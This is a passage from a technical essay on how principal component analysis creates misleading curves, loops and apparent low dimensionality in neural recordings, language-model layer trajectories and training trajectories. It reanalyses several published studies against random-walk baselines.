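With the widest filter, four components explain 97% of the variance of data that contain no signal. The components are sines and cosines in every row of the table, and the filter changes only how many of them explain a substantial share of the variance. High explained variance in the first few components may therefore reflect the width of the filter relative to the length of the recording.

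Measurement can also add smoothness. When brain activity is recorded from outside the head, each sensor picks up activity from many sources, so nearby sensors record similar signals. Hadid and colleagues list this spatial mixing among the difficulties of such recordings. Sampling a continuous process faster adds smoothness over time, because successive measurements become more alike. Onatski and Wang conjecture that the spurious economic factors they describe would also appear in frequently sampled data from a wide range of continuous processes.

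### Small delays add derivatives

Shifts can produce extra components even when every channel carries exactly the same signal. Kobak and colleagues explain how in an appendix. Suppose each neuron i responds with the same bell-shaped pulse z(t), scaled by its own sensitivity a_i. All the responses are then multiples of one curve, and PCA finds one component. Now let each neuron run early or late by a small amount τ_i. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its successive derivatives, gives

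a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t) + ½ a_i τ_i² z″(t)

The second term is a new curve, z′, with its own weights, a_iτ_i. If the delays average zero and are independent of the sensitivities, these weights are nearly orthogonal to the original ones, so z′ appears as a separate component in PCA. The derivative of a single bump rises and then falls through zero, which looks like one cycle of an oscillation. The second derivative adds another swing. Plotting the first component against the second gives a loop that leaves the origin and returns to it, which someone could easily describe as a rotation of the population's activity.

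The size of the effect depends on how the spread of the delays compares with the width of the pulse. If both the pulse and the distribution of delays are Gaussian, with standard deviations σ and s, each component has a constant fraction r of the variance of the one before it:

r = q/(1 + q + √(1 + 2q)), where q = s²/σ²

For many neurons, in a recording long enough that the pulse's average level is negligible, this gives:

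| Spread of delays ÷ width of pulse | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98.1% | 1.9% | below 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 89.9% | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 73.2% | 19.6% | 5.3% |

Delays of a fifth of the pulse's width barely affect a plot, but when the delays equal the full width, a quarter of the variance lies outside PC1.

The derivation came from a puzzle in experimental data. Monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, and reported which had the higher frequency. The dataset combined 832 prefrontal neurons, most of them recorded in different sessions. *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas* (2014), an earlier version of the paper, notes that the second and third components related to the monkey's decision closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one. It concludes that they were probably artifacts of pooling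 neurons across sessions.

That seems likely, but the resemblance doesn't prove it, because neurons that really did track how fast the decision signal was changing would produce the same second component. Recording all the neurons at once would remove the delays between sessions, but some neurons may respond later than others even within one trial. Aligning the data helps with another source of delay. In two experiments where rats worked at their own pace, Kobak and colleagues stretched or compressed each trial so that five events, such as the rat poking its nose into the odour port, happened at the same times in every trial.

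### Large shifts

The Taylor expansion is valid only for small delays. At the other extreme, a signal may be equally likely to start anywhere on a loop. A blog post by Konstantin (2012) demonstrates this case with a sequence of 250 numbers made of 50 random flat steps. He made 1,000 copies, shifted each around the loop by a random amount and ran PCA. The leading components were a sine and a cosine, although the original sequence had no rhythm.

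Averaging over all the starting points makes every position on the loop equivalent, so the covariance matrix is circulant, as for the lake. (The lake is an example of shifted data, because each site's list of species is the previous site's list moved along by one.) The eigenvalues equal the strength of each frequency in the original signal, so PC1 and PC2 have the strongest frequency, which, unlike with smooth data, need not be the slowest. If the data could consist of shifted copies of one irregular signal, then leading components with a fast, regular rhythm do not prove that there is an oscillation.

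### Checks that fail and checks that help

Researchers usually guard against chance patterns with cross-validation, in which they fit the components on part of the data and check whether they also describe the rest. Shinn reports that traditional cross-validation does not detect phantom oscillations. If a researcher splits the channels into two halves, both halves are equally smooth, so both have the same waves. The waves are a reproducible property of the data, and the error is in what people infer from them. Splitting the data by time can expose the artifact, as it did when Moore and Ahmed tried it on a random walk.

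In phantom oscillations, each component has its own frequency, and lower frequencies explain more variance. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of networks trained on the properties of atomic nuclei, summarises this signature from Shinn's paper and uses it to defend its own PCA plots. The network learned a vector for each possible number of protons, and the first two components of these vectors separated even numbers from odd ones and also showed a periodic pattern. The even-odd split is stronger evidence that the structure is real than the periodicity, which smooth or shifted data can also produce. A pattern that alternates at every step has the highest possible frequency in an ordered list, so smoothness would put it last, not among the first two components.

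Another safeguard is to look for the same change in a measurement that doesn't depend on PCA. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) warns that turning points in PCA plots of training can be artifacts of this kind. It treats the trend in its own plot as meaningful only because the networks' error on unfamiliar data followed the same trend.

In their commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording argue that a model more complex than PCA can be easier to interpret if it matches the way the data arose. They give the example of models that detect a pattern wherever it occurs. When neurons respond with different delays, a model that allowed each neuron its own delay could describe the pulse with one curve, whereas PCA needs several.

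But flexible methods can also produce spurious structure. jPCA, a method for finding rotations in neural activity, has found them in data that had none. Contrastive learning trains a model to place some pairs of examples close together and others far apart, and its results depend on which pairs the researcher chooses. Dyer and Kording also consider giving up on simple explanations and training large models to predict brain activity and behaviour, though they concede that such models are neither simple nor interpretable. Researchers who study language models don't have that option, because a large predictive model is what they are trying to explain.

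## Trajectories through the layers of a language model

A path through the layers of a transformer is a running sum, like a random walk, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. The network computes these updates from the text, so they aren't random, but if they are similar in size and nearly perpendicular, the PCA plot will be a parabola regardless of what each update does. Averaging over many texts doesn't prevent this, because the average path is also a running sum of the average updates.

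### Plots that look like stages of processing

In *The purposeful drunkard*, Vaintrob warns about plots of layers in which one behaviour seems to develop with depth and another seems to peak midway. The peak need not fall in the middle. In a random walk, it comes 26% of the way through if the steps steadily shrink to a tenth of their original size, and 74% of the way through if they steadily grow tenfold. In a 32-layer model, the later peak would fall near layer 24, where someone could mistake it for the start of a late stage of processing.

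*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) stacks vectors from every layer and many prompts into one matrix, applies PCA, and finds "smooth and coherent curves" ordered by depth in three models. It presents this ordering as newly revealed structure. PCA of a high-dimensional random walk would also give a smooth curve with its points in order, so these curves are weak evidence for anything beyond gradual change.

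### The curved path in Llama

Fernando and Guitchounts did the most detailed study of this type. They ran 1,000 short Wikipedia passages through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the last token's vector at 64 points, which they call sublayers. On the first two principal components, the passages' vectors followed a common curved path, with larger jumps in later layers.

The common path shows that the layers add similar updates to different texts, since 1,000 unrelated random walks would not follow one another. The curve itself adds little evidence, because a random walk of 64 points in 4,096 dimensions would also look smooth under PCA. Fernando and Guitchounts also found a curved path with an autoencoder, a network they trained to compress each vector to two numbers and then reconstruct it. This evidence is only partly independent, since PCA also minimises squared reconstruction error.

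They describe as unexpected how strongly each unit's value at one sublayer correlates with its value at the next. But a running sum produces such correlations by itself. If every sublayer added an independent update of equal variance, the correlation after ℓ updates would be

√(ℓ/(ℓ + 1))

which is 0.82 after two updates, 0.95 after ten and 0.99 after 63. The reported correlations likewise start above 0.8 and rise with depth.

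Fernando and Guitchounts's strongest evidence comes from an intervention. They laid a grid of points over the plane of PC1 and PC2, converted each point back into 4,096 coordinates, and replaced the model's activation at a chosen layer with the result. When they did this at layer 7, 15 or 23, the path tended to return towards its original course, but at layer 0 or 31 it often ended far away. They interpret the recovery as attractor-like.

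A free random walk would not recover, because its later steps do not depend on its position, so the result is evidence of something more than a random walk. But each substituted vector had the dataset's average value in every direction outside the plane, so the intervention also erased most of the information specific to the text. Measuring the recovery in all 4,096 coordinates and comparing it with recovery from equally large moves in random directions would strengthen the evidence.

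*Chaos in reason* (2026) distinguishes a path through the layers from a path across generated tokens at one fixed layer. On a path through the layers, the rule that moves the vector changes at each step, because every layer has its own weights. Attractors and periodic orbits normally describe what happens when the same rule is applied repeatedly, so the word "attractor" may not have its usual meaning for these paths.

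### A value plotted against its own slope

Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each unit's value against its gradient, the rate at which the value changes from one sublayer to the next. They added up the changes in direction along each unit's path in this plot. The mean total was 10.74 full rotations per unit, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. They concluded that the units trace unstable periodic orbits.

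This conclusion is questionable because the choice of axes produces rotation. The horizontal axis shows a value and the vertical axis shows its slope. The point therefore moves right in the upper half of the plot while the value rises, and left in the lower half while it falls, so each rise and fall makes a clockwise loop.

For example, take the repeating sequence 0, 1, 0, −1, and estimate the slope at each place as half the difference between the next value and the previous one. The plotted points are (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), which go clockwise around a circle. Running the sequence backwards reverses the order of the points and flips the sign of every slope, so the path is still clockwise.

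Random walks also rotate under this slope formula. If the steps are independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected turning is √2/8 of a rotation for each change of direction. A path of 64 points has 62 such changes, which gives 11.0 rotations, compared with the reported mean of 10.74. If attention and MLP updates differ in size, the expected number is lower, about 8 in the most extreme case.

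The shuffle control depends on a detail that the paper's description leaves out, which is whether the slopes were recalculated from the shuffled values. The two possibilities give very different results:

| Sequence of 64 values | Expected rotations |
|---|---|
| Random walk | 11 |
| Shuffled values, slopes recalculated | About 15 |
| Shuffled values, each keeping its original slope | 0 |

Recalculating the slopes after shuffling the values increases the rotation, because a shuffled sequence rises and falls more often. If each value keeps its original slope, every ordering of the points is as likely as its reverse, so the turns cancel on average. The reported rotation in the shuffled control was close to zero, so Fernando and Guitchounts probably shuffled each value together with its slope. The slopes would then no longer match the changes from one value to the next, and that match is what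 produces rotation in any sequence.

This objection is based on the published formula, not on an experiment with Llama. To test it, a researcher could generate 64-point random walks with the same step sizes as the real units, calculate their slopes in the same way, and count their rotations. If the real units rotated as much as the walks, the rotations would not be evidence of periodic orbits. The outward spirals that Fernando and Guitchounts describe need the same kind of comparison, because a random walk whose steps grow with depth would also make wider loops in later layers.

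### The dispute over motor cortex

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about rotations. In 2012, Mark Churchland and colleagues reported that activity in the motor cortex of monkeys rotates in the same direction during many different reaches. They found the rotations with jPCA and interpreted them as a sign that motor cortex generates movement through its own dynamics.

Mikhail Lebedev and colleagues reanalysed such data in 2019 and argued that the rotations arise simply because different neurons reach peak activity at different times. A population whose neurons fire in a consistent sequence will trace a loop, much as a pulse plotted against its derivative does. On this view, the rotation describes the data correctly but adds little to the observation that the neurons fire in sequence.

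The evidence for rotation in Llama's units is weaker than the evidence in motor cortex. Churchland and colleagues plotted combinations of neurons against one another, which would not have produced a loop if the neurons had all peaked together. The Llama plots show a unit against its own slope, which almost always produces a loop.

### How close real updates come to a random walk

The angles between successive updates are a more direct test than a plot. Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, followed one word from each of 100 sentences through the layers of 12 models related to BERT, an early transformer. For every word they also generated 1,000 random paths with the same step lengths. They counted how many turns were flatter than 80° or sharper than 100°.

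The random paths had almost no turns that were more than 10° from a right angle. The smaller version of BERT had 45 out of 1,100, and the larger had 633 out of 2,300, so the updates do not point in independent random directions. But the same counts imply that 96% of the turns in the smaller BERT, and 72% in the larger one, were within 10° of a right angle. Across the 12 models, the figure ranged from 61% to 96%. These paths are close enough to random walks that a parabola is still a serious possibility, although the test compares only neighbouring steps, and the shape of a PCA plot depends on all of them.

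Di Sipio and colleagues also divided the length of each path by the straight-line distance between its ends. In the larger BERT the ratio was 10.07, compared with 4.72 for the random paths, so the real paths finished less than half as far from their starting points. They explain such results with an analogy to general relativity, in which attention curves the space that words move through. A more ordinary explanation is that BERT and its relatives rescale the running total after each layer, which acts like a pull towards the centre. Most current models, including Llama, do not rescale the total itself between layers.

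A second random-walk comparison comes from *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of token compression. It counts the principal components needed to explain 99% of a trajectory's variance, then repeats the count on random walks with the same jump sizes:

| Model | Real trajectory | Matched random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | 13.1 | 14.7 |
| 360 million parameters | 15.3 | 18.3 |
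| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8 | 51.3 |

For the small models, a random walk would show most of the same apparent low dimensionality, as *Progressive Cramming* acknowledges. Llama's trajectory spreads over 82.8 dimensions, more than its matched random walk and more than the 61 components that even an endless random walk with equal steps would need. Without the random-walk comparison, 82.8 dimensions out of 4,096 would have looked low.

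Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, treated layer paths as a kind of random motion. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into 50-token pieces and followed the last token of each through the 24 layers of GPT-2 medium. In their model, the whole cloud of vectors rotates and stretches from layer to layer, and each vector also receives random noise whose variance grows by a factor of about e^0.18 per layer.

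This was enough to reproduce the cloud. Sarfati and colleagues trained a linear classifier to distinguish real positions from positions predicted by the rotation and stretch alone, and its accuracy was between 46% and 61%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-2's path for a given text is still completely determined, and the "noise" stands for everything about the text that the average motion leaves out. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the meaning lies in these individual differences.

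In control experiments, strings of random tokens followed a path similar to that of real text, although a linear classifier could separate the two at every layer. The common path therefore depends mostly on the model and only slightly on the language. It also depends on training. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the vectors moved along straight, almost parallel lines. When only the second half of the layers had random weights, the vectors stopped advancing at layer 12 and drifted around that position.

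These results show that training creates the common motion. They don't rule out random-walk geometry in trained models, because an untrained network is a poor substitute for a random walk with steps as large as a trained model's. Sarfati and colleagues took their axes from the vectors at a single layer, so their plots lack the parabola that fitting the axes to the whole path automatically produces.

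### When a few large vectors take over PC1

PCA gives weight to each vector according to its squared distance from the mean, so a single large vector can determine PC1. Suppose 999 vectors of length 10 point in random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions, and one more vector has length 1,000. The squared lengths of the 999 add up to 99,900, and the square of the large one is 1,000,000. PC1 points along the large vector and explains

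1,000,000 / 1,099,900 ≈ 91%

of the variance. (Subtracting the mean barely changes this.) The plot shows one distant dot and a clump, and the 91% says almost nothing about how the other 999 vectors are arranged.

Language models do contain such vectors. Massive activations are extremely large values that appear in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first. They help create attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined 65,535 activations from the middle of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. The correlation between a token's coordinate on PC1 and the length of its vector was above 0.999, so PC1 was in effect a measure of length.

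They also recalculated PC1 after leaving out the first token of each text:

| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | PC1's share, without first tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Studies that use only the last token, such as Fernando and Guitchounts's, therefore avoid the problem in Llama. This precaution may not be enough in Qwen or Pythia, where large vectors also occur later in the text.

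Massive activations can make a model's layers look like a sequence of stages. In the smaller Pythia-160M, PC1 explains 10% of the variance after the first layer, 93% by the fourth, 45% after the eleventh and only 6% after the final normalisation. In versions of the model with random weights, PC1's share stays near 4–5% throughout. A few huge values that appear in the early layers and lose their dominance near the output would explain this pattern, and more simply than the idea that the model compresses information onto one direction and then releases it.

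PC1 still matters to the model. When Delisle and Tan replaced every token's PC1 value in Llama with the overall average, the model's prediction error rose from 2.60 to 4.61, but it stayed at 2.60 when they used the average for each token's position instead. Llama needs the large value at the first token, but that value carries almost no information about what the text says.

Gradual growth in variance causes a milder version of the same effect when a researcher fits one set of axes to all the layers. If variance grows by a factor of e^0.18 per layer, as the noise does in GPT-2 medium, the last four of 24 layers contribute about 52% of the total, so the axes mostly describe those layers. This imbalance could partly explain why Fernando and Guitchounts find, from pooled data, that later layers need fewer components than earlier ones.

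*The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) corrects for growth across layers by scaling every layer's cloud of activations to the same size before fitting the axes. It follows 25,268 tokens through 13 points in the model. The first 16 components explain 82.7% of the pooled variance, but only 12% of the variance at the first point, 79% midway and 52% at the output. Rescaling makes the layers count equally, but they still vary in different directions, so one set of axes cannot represent all of them well. The study then tests whether a token's position predicts its next step by comparing predictions on unseen tokens with those of simple models that ignore position. This test is more informative than a smooth curve, which is almost guaranteed to appear, because position could turn out not to improve the predictions.

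### Measurements that do not depend on the plot

Several studies from 2026 use projections only as illustrations and compute their measurements from all the coordinates. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, gave Llama true and false statements and told it either to answer honestly or to lie. At each layer, they subtracted the average vector for false statements from the average vector for true ones, separately for the two instructions. The two resulting vectors were roughly parallel in the early layers, became perpendicular in the middle layers and ended up nearly opposite.

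Yang and colleagues calculated these angles in the full residual stream, so the choice of principal components cannot have produced them. A random walk does not explain them either, because adding unrelated updates to both arrows would bring them closer to perpendicular but would not make them point in opposite directions. The meaning of the rotation is less certain. Late layers have to prepare the answer, and a model told to lie answers "false" to a true statement, so some reversal would occur in any model that followed the instruction.

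Yang and colleagues also copied the activity of selected attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer, from lying runs into honest ones. Copying a handful of these heads shifted both the answer and the arrow, while copying the same number of randomly chosen heads did almost nothing. They conclude that the rotation and the lie have a common cause, but they don't claim that the rotation causes the lie.

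Measurements made in the full space also need a baseline. In *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026) studied two methods, CODI and COCONUT, that let a model reason in a series of vectors instead of written words. They recorded six vectors for each maths problem and measured the cosine between each step and the next. A cosine of 1 means the path continues straight, and −1 means it reverses direction.

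In the basic version of CODI, the cosines between consecutive steps were mostly negative, which Duraipandian and colleagues describe as opposing transitions. But six unrelated vectors would also give a negative value. If z_1, z_2 and z_3 are independent and of equal length, the steps z_2 − z_1 and z_3 − z_2 share only z_2, with opposite signs. Their inner product is about −|z_2|² and each has a squared length of about 2|z_2|², so the cosine is about −0.5. For a random walk, it is about 0. With additional training supervision, CODI's cosines moved closer to zero. This could reflect a change from scattered points to a path that accumulates, which could be checked by comparing the cosines with −0.5 and 0.

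Claims that trajectories are low-dimensional need a reference value for the same reason. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) reports that reasoning trajectories in all the models it tested collapse onto low-dimensional surfaces. Even a long random walk has a participation ratio of only 2.5, so it is more informative to compare trajectories with random walks of the same length and step sizes, as in *Progressive Cramming*.

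In *Hallucination Basins*, Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) define basins of attraction directly from the activation vectors, without a projection. At each layer, they average the vectors from 1,000 uninformative inputs, such as empty strings and single words, and define a basin as a ball around that average. They propose that a path that enters a basin stays inside it through later layers, while the model stops using its context and hallucinates. Factual and hallucinated answers separated more clearly for questions with one factual answer than for summaries. They also report that pushing vectors from factual answers towards a basin made hallucination more likely. This is better evidence for their idea than the shape of any path. However, their distances still depend on the lengths of the vectors, so a few massive activations could dominate them as they dominate PC1.

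## Curves in training trajectories

During training, a network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, are also a running sum. They start at random values, and each training step adds a small update that is partly random because it uses a random batch of examples. A plot of weights over training is therefore at least as likely to show random-walk curves as a plot of layers is.

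### Plotting a training run

To draw such a plot, a researcher saves copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training. Each checkpoint's weights form one row of a matrix, and PCA projects the rows. The rows can instead hold the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs. The choice matters because very different weights can give identical outputs. For example, if two hidden units swap places and keep their connections, the weight vector changes but the outputs stay the same.

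Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recount how researchers came to apply principal component analysis to training trajectories. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a network's error along the straight line from its initial weights to its final ones, and found that it often fell steadily. In 2016, Eliana Lorch proposed projecting the whole trajectory onto its principal components. Hao Li and colleagues explored the technique further in 2018 and noted that the first two components held most of the variance. The first two components of a long random walk also hold 76% of its variance, so this finding does not by itself show that training uses only a few of the millions of available directions.

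### Two networks compared with a random walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared two real training runs with random walks. One was a linear model, which only takes weighted sums of pixels. They trained it for 10,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and it reached 29.1% accuracy. The other was ResNet-50, which they trained for 150,000 steps on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and which reached 71.5%. They recorded the weights at every step in windows of 1,500 steps at the beginning, middle and end of training, and every 100 steps over the whole run. (Their plots of the linear model use windows of 1,000 steps.)

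ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, too many for PCA to be practical, so the weights were first projected onto 30,000 random directions. This hardly affects the PCA results, because the projection typically changes the squared distance between two checkpoints by only about 0.8%.

In the middle of training, ResNet-50's curves were almost identical to those of a random walk. The variances of its components also followed the random-walk pattern, except that PC1's variance was larger, especially at the end of training. This flared the ends of the parabola, as drift does. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein infer that the network moves in a consistent direction over long stretches. They compare training to a process that starts far from a minimum and is still moving toward it.

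Some of the extra variance could come from the momentum setting of 0.9842. In a random walk with no overall direction, this momentum would raise PC1's share of the variance over 1,500 steps from 61% to about 68%. A much larger share would need another explanation, such as drift.

The linear model departed from a random walk in a different way, with more directed movement early on, and had largely converged by the middle of training. The components other than PC1 then had similar variances, and plots of the later components looked like clouds, as they do for a random walk pulled toward a centre. Over the whole run, both networks resembled a random walk whose steps shrink.

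The comparison shows that a successful training run and an undirected one can produce nearly the same curve. It doesn't show that training is undirected, since ResNet-50 did learn to recognise images. The excess on PC1 is better evidence of directed movement than the arch is.

### A sampler suspected of hidden bias

In *The purposeful drunkard*, Vaintrob describes being misled by such a curve while working with Nina Panickssery on networks that do modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). They explored the weights around a trained network with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampler that combines small downhill steps with random noise. All their large-scale measurements suggested that the sampler was unbiased, but its path on the first two principal components looked like a slightly more elaborate version of the random-walk curve.

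They concluded that the sampler must still be biased in some hidden directions that did not affect their measurements. Vaintrob warned other SGLD users about this bias, and only later ran PCA on simulated random walks and recognised the shape.

The curve was still somewhat informative, because a smooth arch instead of a cloud suggests that the sampler had not yet settled in some directions where the pull toward the centre was weak. An unbiased but slow sampler could therefore have produced the plot. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that averaging the positions of such a process improves the estimate of its centre only after the process has run for much longer than its settling time. The slowness may not have affected quantities based on the network's error, because the error changes little along the directions where the pull is weak.

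### Language models whose weights keep moving

The random-walk comparison also applies to the late training of language models. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) measured how the squared distance between two checkpoints grows with the number of steps between them, using Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints. In a random walk, the squared distance is proportional to the number of steps, so the exponent is 1. For the weights of five Pythia models between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the exponents ranged from 0.83 to 1.1.

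Kishino and colleagues also represented each checkpoint as a vector of the log-probabilities it gave to 10,000 texts. For these vectors the exponents were only 0.15 to 0.33, so the models' behaviour had nearly stopped changing while the weights kept drifting. They suggest this happens because many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour.

The difference affects how much variance PC1 explains. With the 11 checkpoints in that range, one every 1,000 steps, PC1 would explain about 62% of the variance if an exponent of 1 held between every pair, and about 21% if the exponent were 0.2. A PCA plot of late weights would therefore probably show a clear arch even though the model's behaviour was barely changing, and a plot of outputs would show a much weaker one.

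Low dimensionality can also disappear when an analysis includes more rows. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) examined the unembedding matrix, which turns a model's last activation into a score for each possible next token and has one row per token. It pooled the rows from 45 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and fitted a single subspace to them. A subspace with 256 of the 768 possible dimensions explained only 41% of the variance. For Pythia-1B, 256 dimensions explained 23%.

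If each checkpoint had been a single row, the 45 rows could have spanned at most 44 dimensions, and a random walk of 45 points needs only 11 components to explain 95% of the variance. A low count from one row per checkpoint would therefore not have shown that the tokens' vectors stay in a small subspace.

### A turning point with outside evidence

The strongest case for a meaningful curve comes from *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, in which Liam Carroll and colleagues trained 24 transformers with 2.65 million parameters each. Every input was a sequence of 16 pairs. Each pair consisted of a list of eight numbers and a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The eight hidden weights, called the task, stayed the same within a sequence, and the model had to infer them from the earlier pairs.

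The models were trained on different numbers of tasks, from 1 to 32,768, and one model received a new task every time. Two strategies work well. One is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the hidden weights from the examples alone and works on any task. The other is to memorise the training tasks and favour the ones that fit the examples best, which is more accurate on those tasks but fails on new ones.

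Models with up to 128 tasks eventually memorised, and those with 362 or more stayed close to ridge regression. Models with 16 to 128 tasks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. Their error on new tasks, the out-of-distribution loss, fell and then rose. It was lowest around step 2,600 for the model with 16 tasks and around step 14,700 for the one with 128.

Carroll and colleagues saved 2,203 checkpoints of each model and recorded 8,192 predictions from each checkpoint. They put all 24 models into one PCA so that every curve was on the same axes. The models trained on few tasks went straight towards memorisation. As the number of tasks rose, the curves bent further towards ridge regression before heading towards memorisation. PC2 turned where the out-of-distribution loss was lowest.

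They trust the turning point because it agrees with the loss, and this agreement is more convincing because it holds for a whole series of models. A random-walk artifact could turn at the loss minimum in one model by coincidence, but there is no obvious reason for it to keep doing so across the series as the minimum moves later in training.

Two further results support their reading. PC2 depended more on predictions early in a sequence, where the two strategies differ most. They also measured each model's distance from both strategies using all 8,192 predictions, without PCA, and these distances confirmed which models came close to ridge regression on the way. The evidence that the detour is real therefore doesn't depend on the PCA plot. PCA helped by finding the difference between the strategies without requiring them to be specified in advance.

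The first two components explained only 27.5% of the variance, far less than the 76% expected from a single random walk, so the plot's usefulness does not come from capturing a high share of the variance. Carroll and colleagues accept that their curves are distorted Lissajous curves and base their interpretation on the differences between models. An arch shared by all 24 models could still be an artifact.

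### How the choice of checkpoints moves the turn

PCA gives every checkpoint equal weight, so a part of training with more checkpoints has more influence on the axes. Carroll and colleagues combined two schedules. One saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. The other spaced 1,000 checkpoints logarithmically, which packs them into early training, although many of the earliest ones coincide after rounding. The share in the first 1,000 of the 150,000 steps is very different:

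| Schedule | Distinct checkpoints | In the first 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 1,501 | 11 |
| Logarithmic | About 710 | About 290 |
| Combined | 2,203 | About 300 |

When they repeated the PCA on each schedule separately, the logarithmically spaced checkpoints gave curves similar to those from the combined set. The evenly spaced checkpoints gave curves different enough that they suspected other kinds of variation were dominating.

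Changing only the checkpoint schedule can move the apparent change of course in a random walk by more than 40,000 steps. With evenly spaced checkpoints, PC2 turns halfway through, at step 75,000 of 150,000. With logarithmic spacing, the same calculation gives a turn near step 33,000, a little over a fifth of the way through. A turning point that stays at the same training step under both schedules is harder to dismiss as an artifact.

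### The developmental clock

A commenter on *The purposeful drunkard* argued that it is also possible to be too suspicious of these curves. The commenter suggested that if a network develops in stages, PC1 will tend to be a "developmental clock" that measures progress through the stages instead of the number of training steps. The turn in PC2 would then mark the middle of development, even if that came early or late in training. Each later component would split the intervals left by those before it.

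The commenter reported seeing this in a few systems and having an unfinished proof, but advised treating the idea with some skepticism.

Part of the conjecture follows from the random-walk calculation, where the turn comes about halfway through the distance travelled, so PC1 does track how much the network has changed. It is less clear that the turn identifies a particular stage. Suppose a network stays still for a while, jumps, stays still for equally long, makes an equal jump in a perpendicular direction and stays still again. Its checkpoints form three clusters, and PC2 reaches its extreme at the middle one, so the turn marks the stable stage between the jumps.

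Three such jumps produce four clusters, arranged like the points A to D in the first worked example. B and C have the same height on PC2, so the top of the arch falls on the jump between them, and the turn now marks a transition. In both cases the turn comes in the middle of development, as the conjecture predicts, but its position doesn't show whether anything important happened there. To find out, a researcher needs a separate measurement, such as the out-of-distribution loss.

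### Looking at what the components contain

The make-up of a component can be better evidence than the shape of its curve. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, studied a language model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. At many checkpoints, they estimated how strongly each head responds to a small change in the data, such as adding more computer code or legal text. Each row of their matrix held the 16 heads' responses to one kind of text at one checkpoint.

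Three components explained 98% of the variance. This is not surprising with only 16 columns, particularly since PC1, which explained 86%, was roughly an average of all the heads. In the second layer, PC2 picked out the heads that handle common sequences of tokens, and PC3 picked out the induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Earlier research had already identified both groups.

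A random walk would also give smooth curves, but it would not be expected to group the heads by function. Baker and colleagues also found broadly the same grouping in a separate PCA of responses to individual tokens at the end of training. That dataset has no sequence of checkpoints, so an artifact of training order cannot explain the agreement. The two analyses are not fully independent, because the first uses averages of the kind of token-level response used in the second.

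### Many networks on one path

A low-dimensional result means more when it covers many separate runs. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10 for *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023), varying the architecture, size, training algorithm, data processing and random starting weights. They saved each one at about 70 points during training, giving 151,407 models.

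They compared the models by the probabilities they assigned to each label for 50,000 images. For models u and v, the distance was

d(u, v) = −(1/N) Σ_n log Σ_c √(p_u(c|n) p_v(c|n))

where n runs over the N images and c over the ten classes. The inner sum is 1 when two models assign the same probabilities to an image, so identical models have distance zero. They then drew a map from the table of distances with a relative of PCA. Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure in the table by a measure called explained stress, and 50 dimensions captured 98%, although the predictions had 450,000 dimensions.

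A figure of 76% would not be remarkable for a single run, because a long random walk would reach about 92% on the same measure. But 2,296 unrelated random walks from a common starting point would reach less than 0.1%, because each would move in different directions. The networks must therefore have had a great deal in common.

Some of this comes from their shared endpoints. Networks usually begin near "ignorance", assigning every class equal probability, and successful ones finish near the correct labels. Mao and colleagues built a second map from only four points: ignorance, the correct labels, and the average predictions of models about 20% and 80% of the way between them. After they left out models far from the main path, this map preserved the distances about as well as the original. They suggest that the networks learn the same easy images first and the same difficult ones last.

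Shared endpoints don't fully explain the structure in these trajectories. Mao and colleagues first trained some networks on random labels so that they would start from very different predictions, and these networks' paths quickly merged with those of the others. The team also compared whole trajectories at equal stages of progress, using the full distances, and found that architecture separated the trajectories more than the training algorithm did.

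The map's method allows some axes to subtract from the distance between two points instead of adding to it, and PC2 was one of these axes. Some models therefore look far from the correct labels on the map even though their predictions are close to them.

By contrast, a few components could not explain the weights when Mao and colleagues pooled runs of one configuration from different random starts. The variance explained by the leading components fell in proportion to the number of starts, as it would for unrelated random walks. So networks can learn the same behaviour in the same order while their weights move in unrelated directions.

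In a follow-up, *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025) asked whether the common path is specific to deep networks and found that linear models follow a similar one. A map built only from linear models represented the deep networks almost as well as a map built from all of them.

For linear regression they could derive the reason. If r_t is the list of errors on the training examples after t steps, then

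r_t = (I − αK)^t r_0

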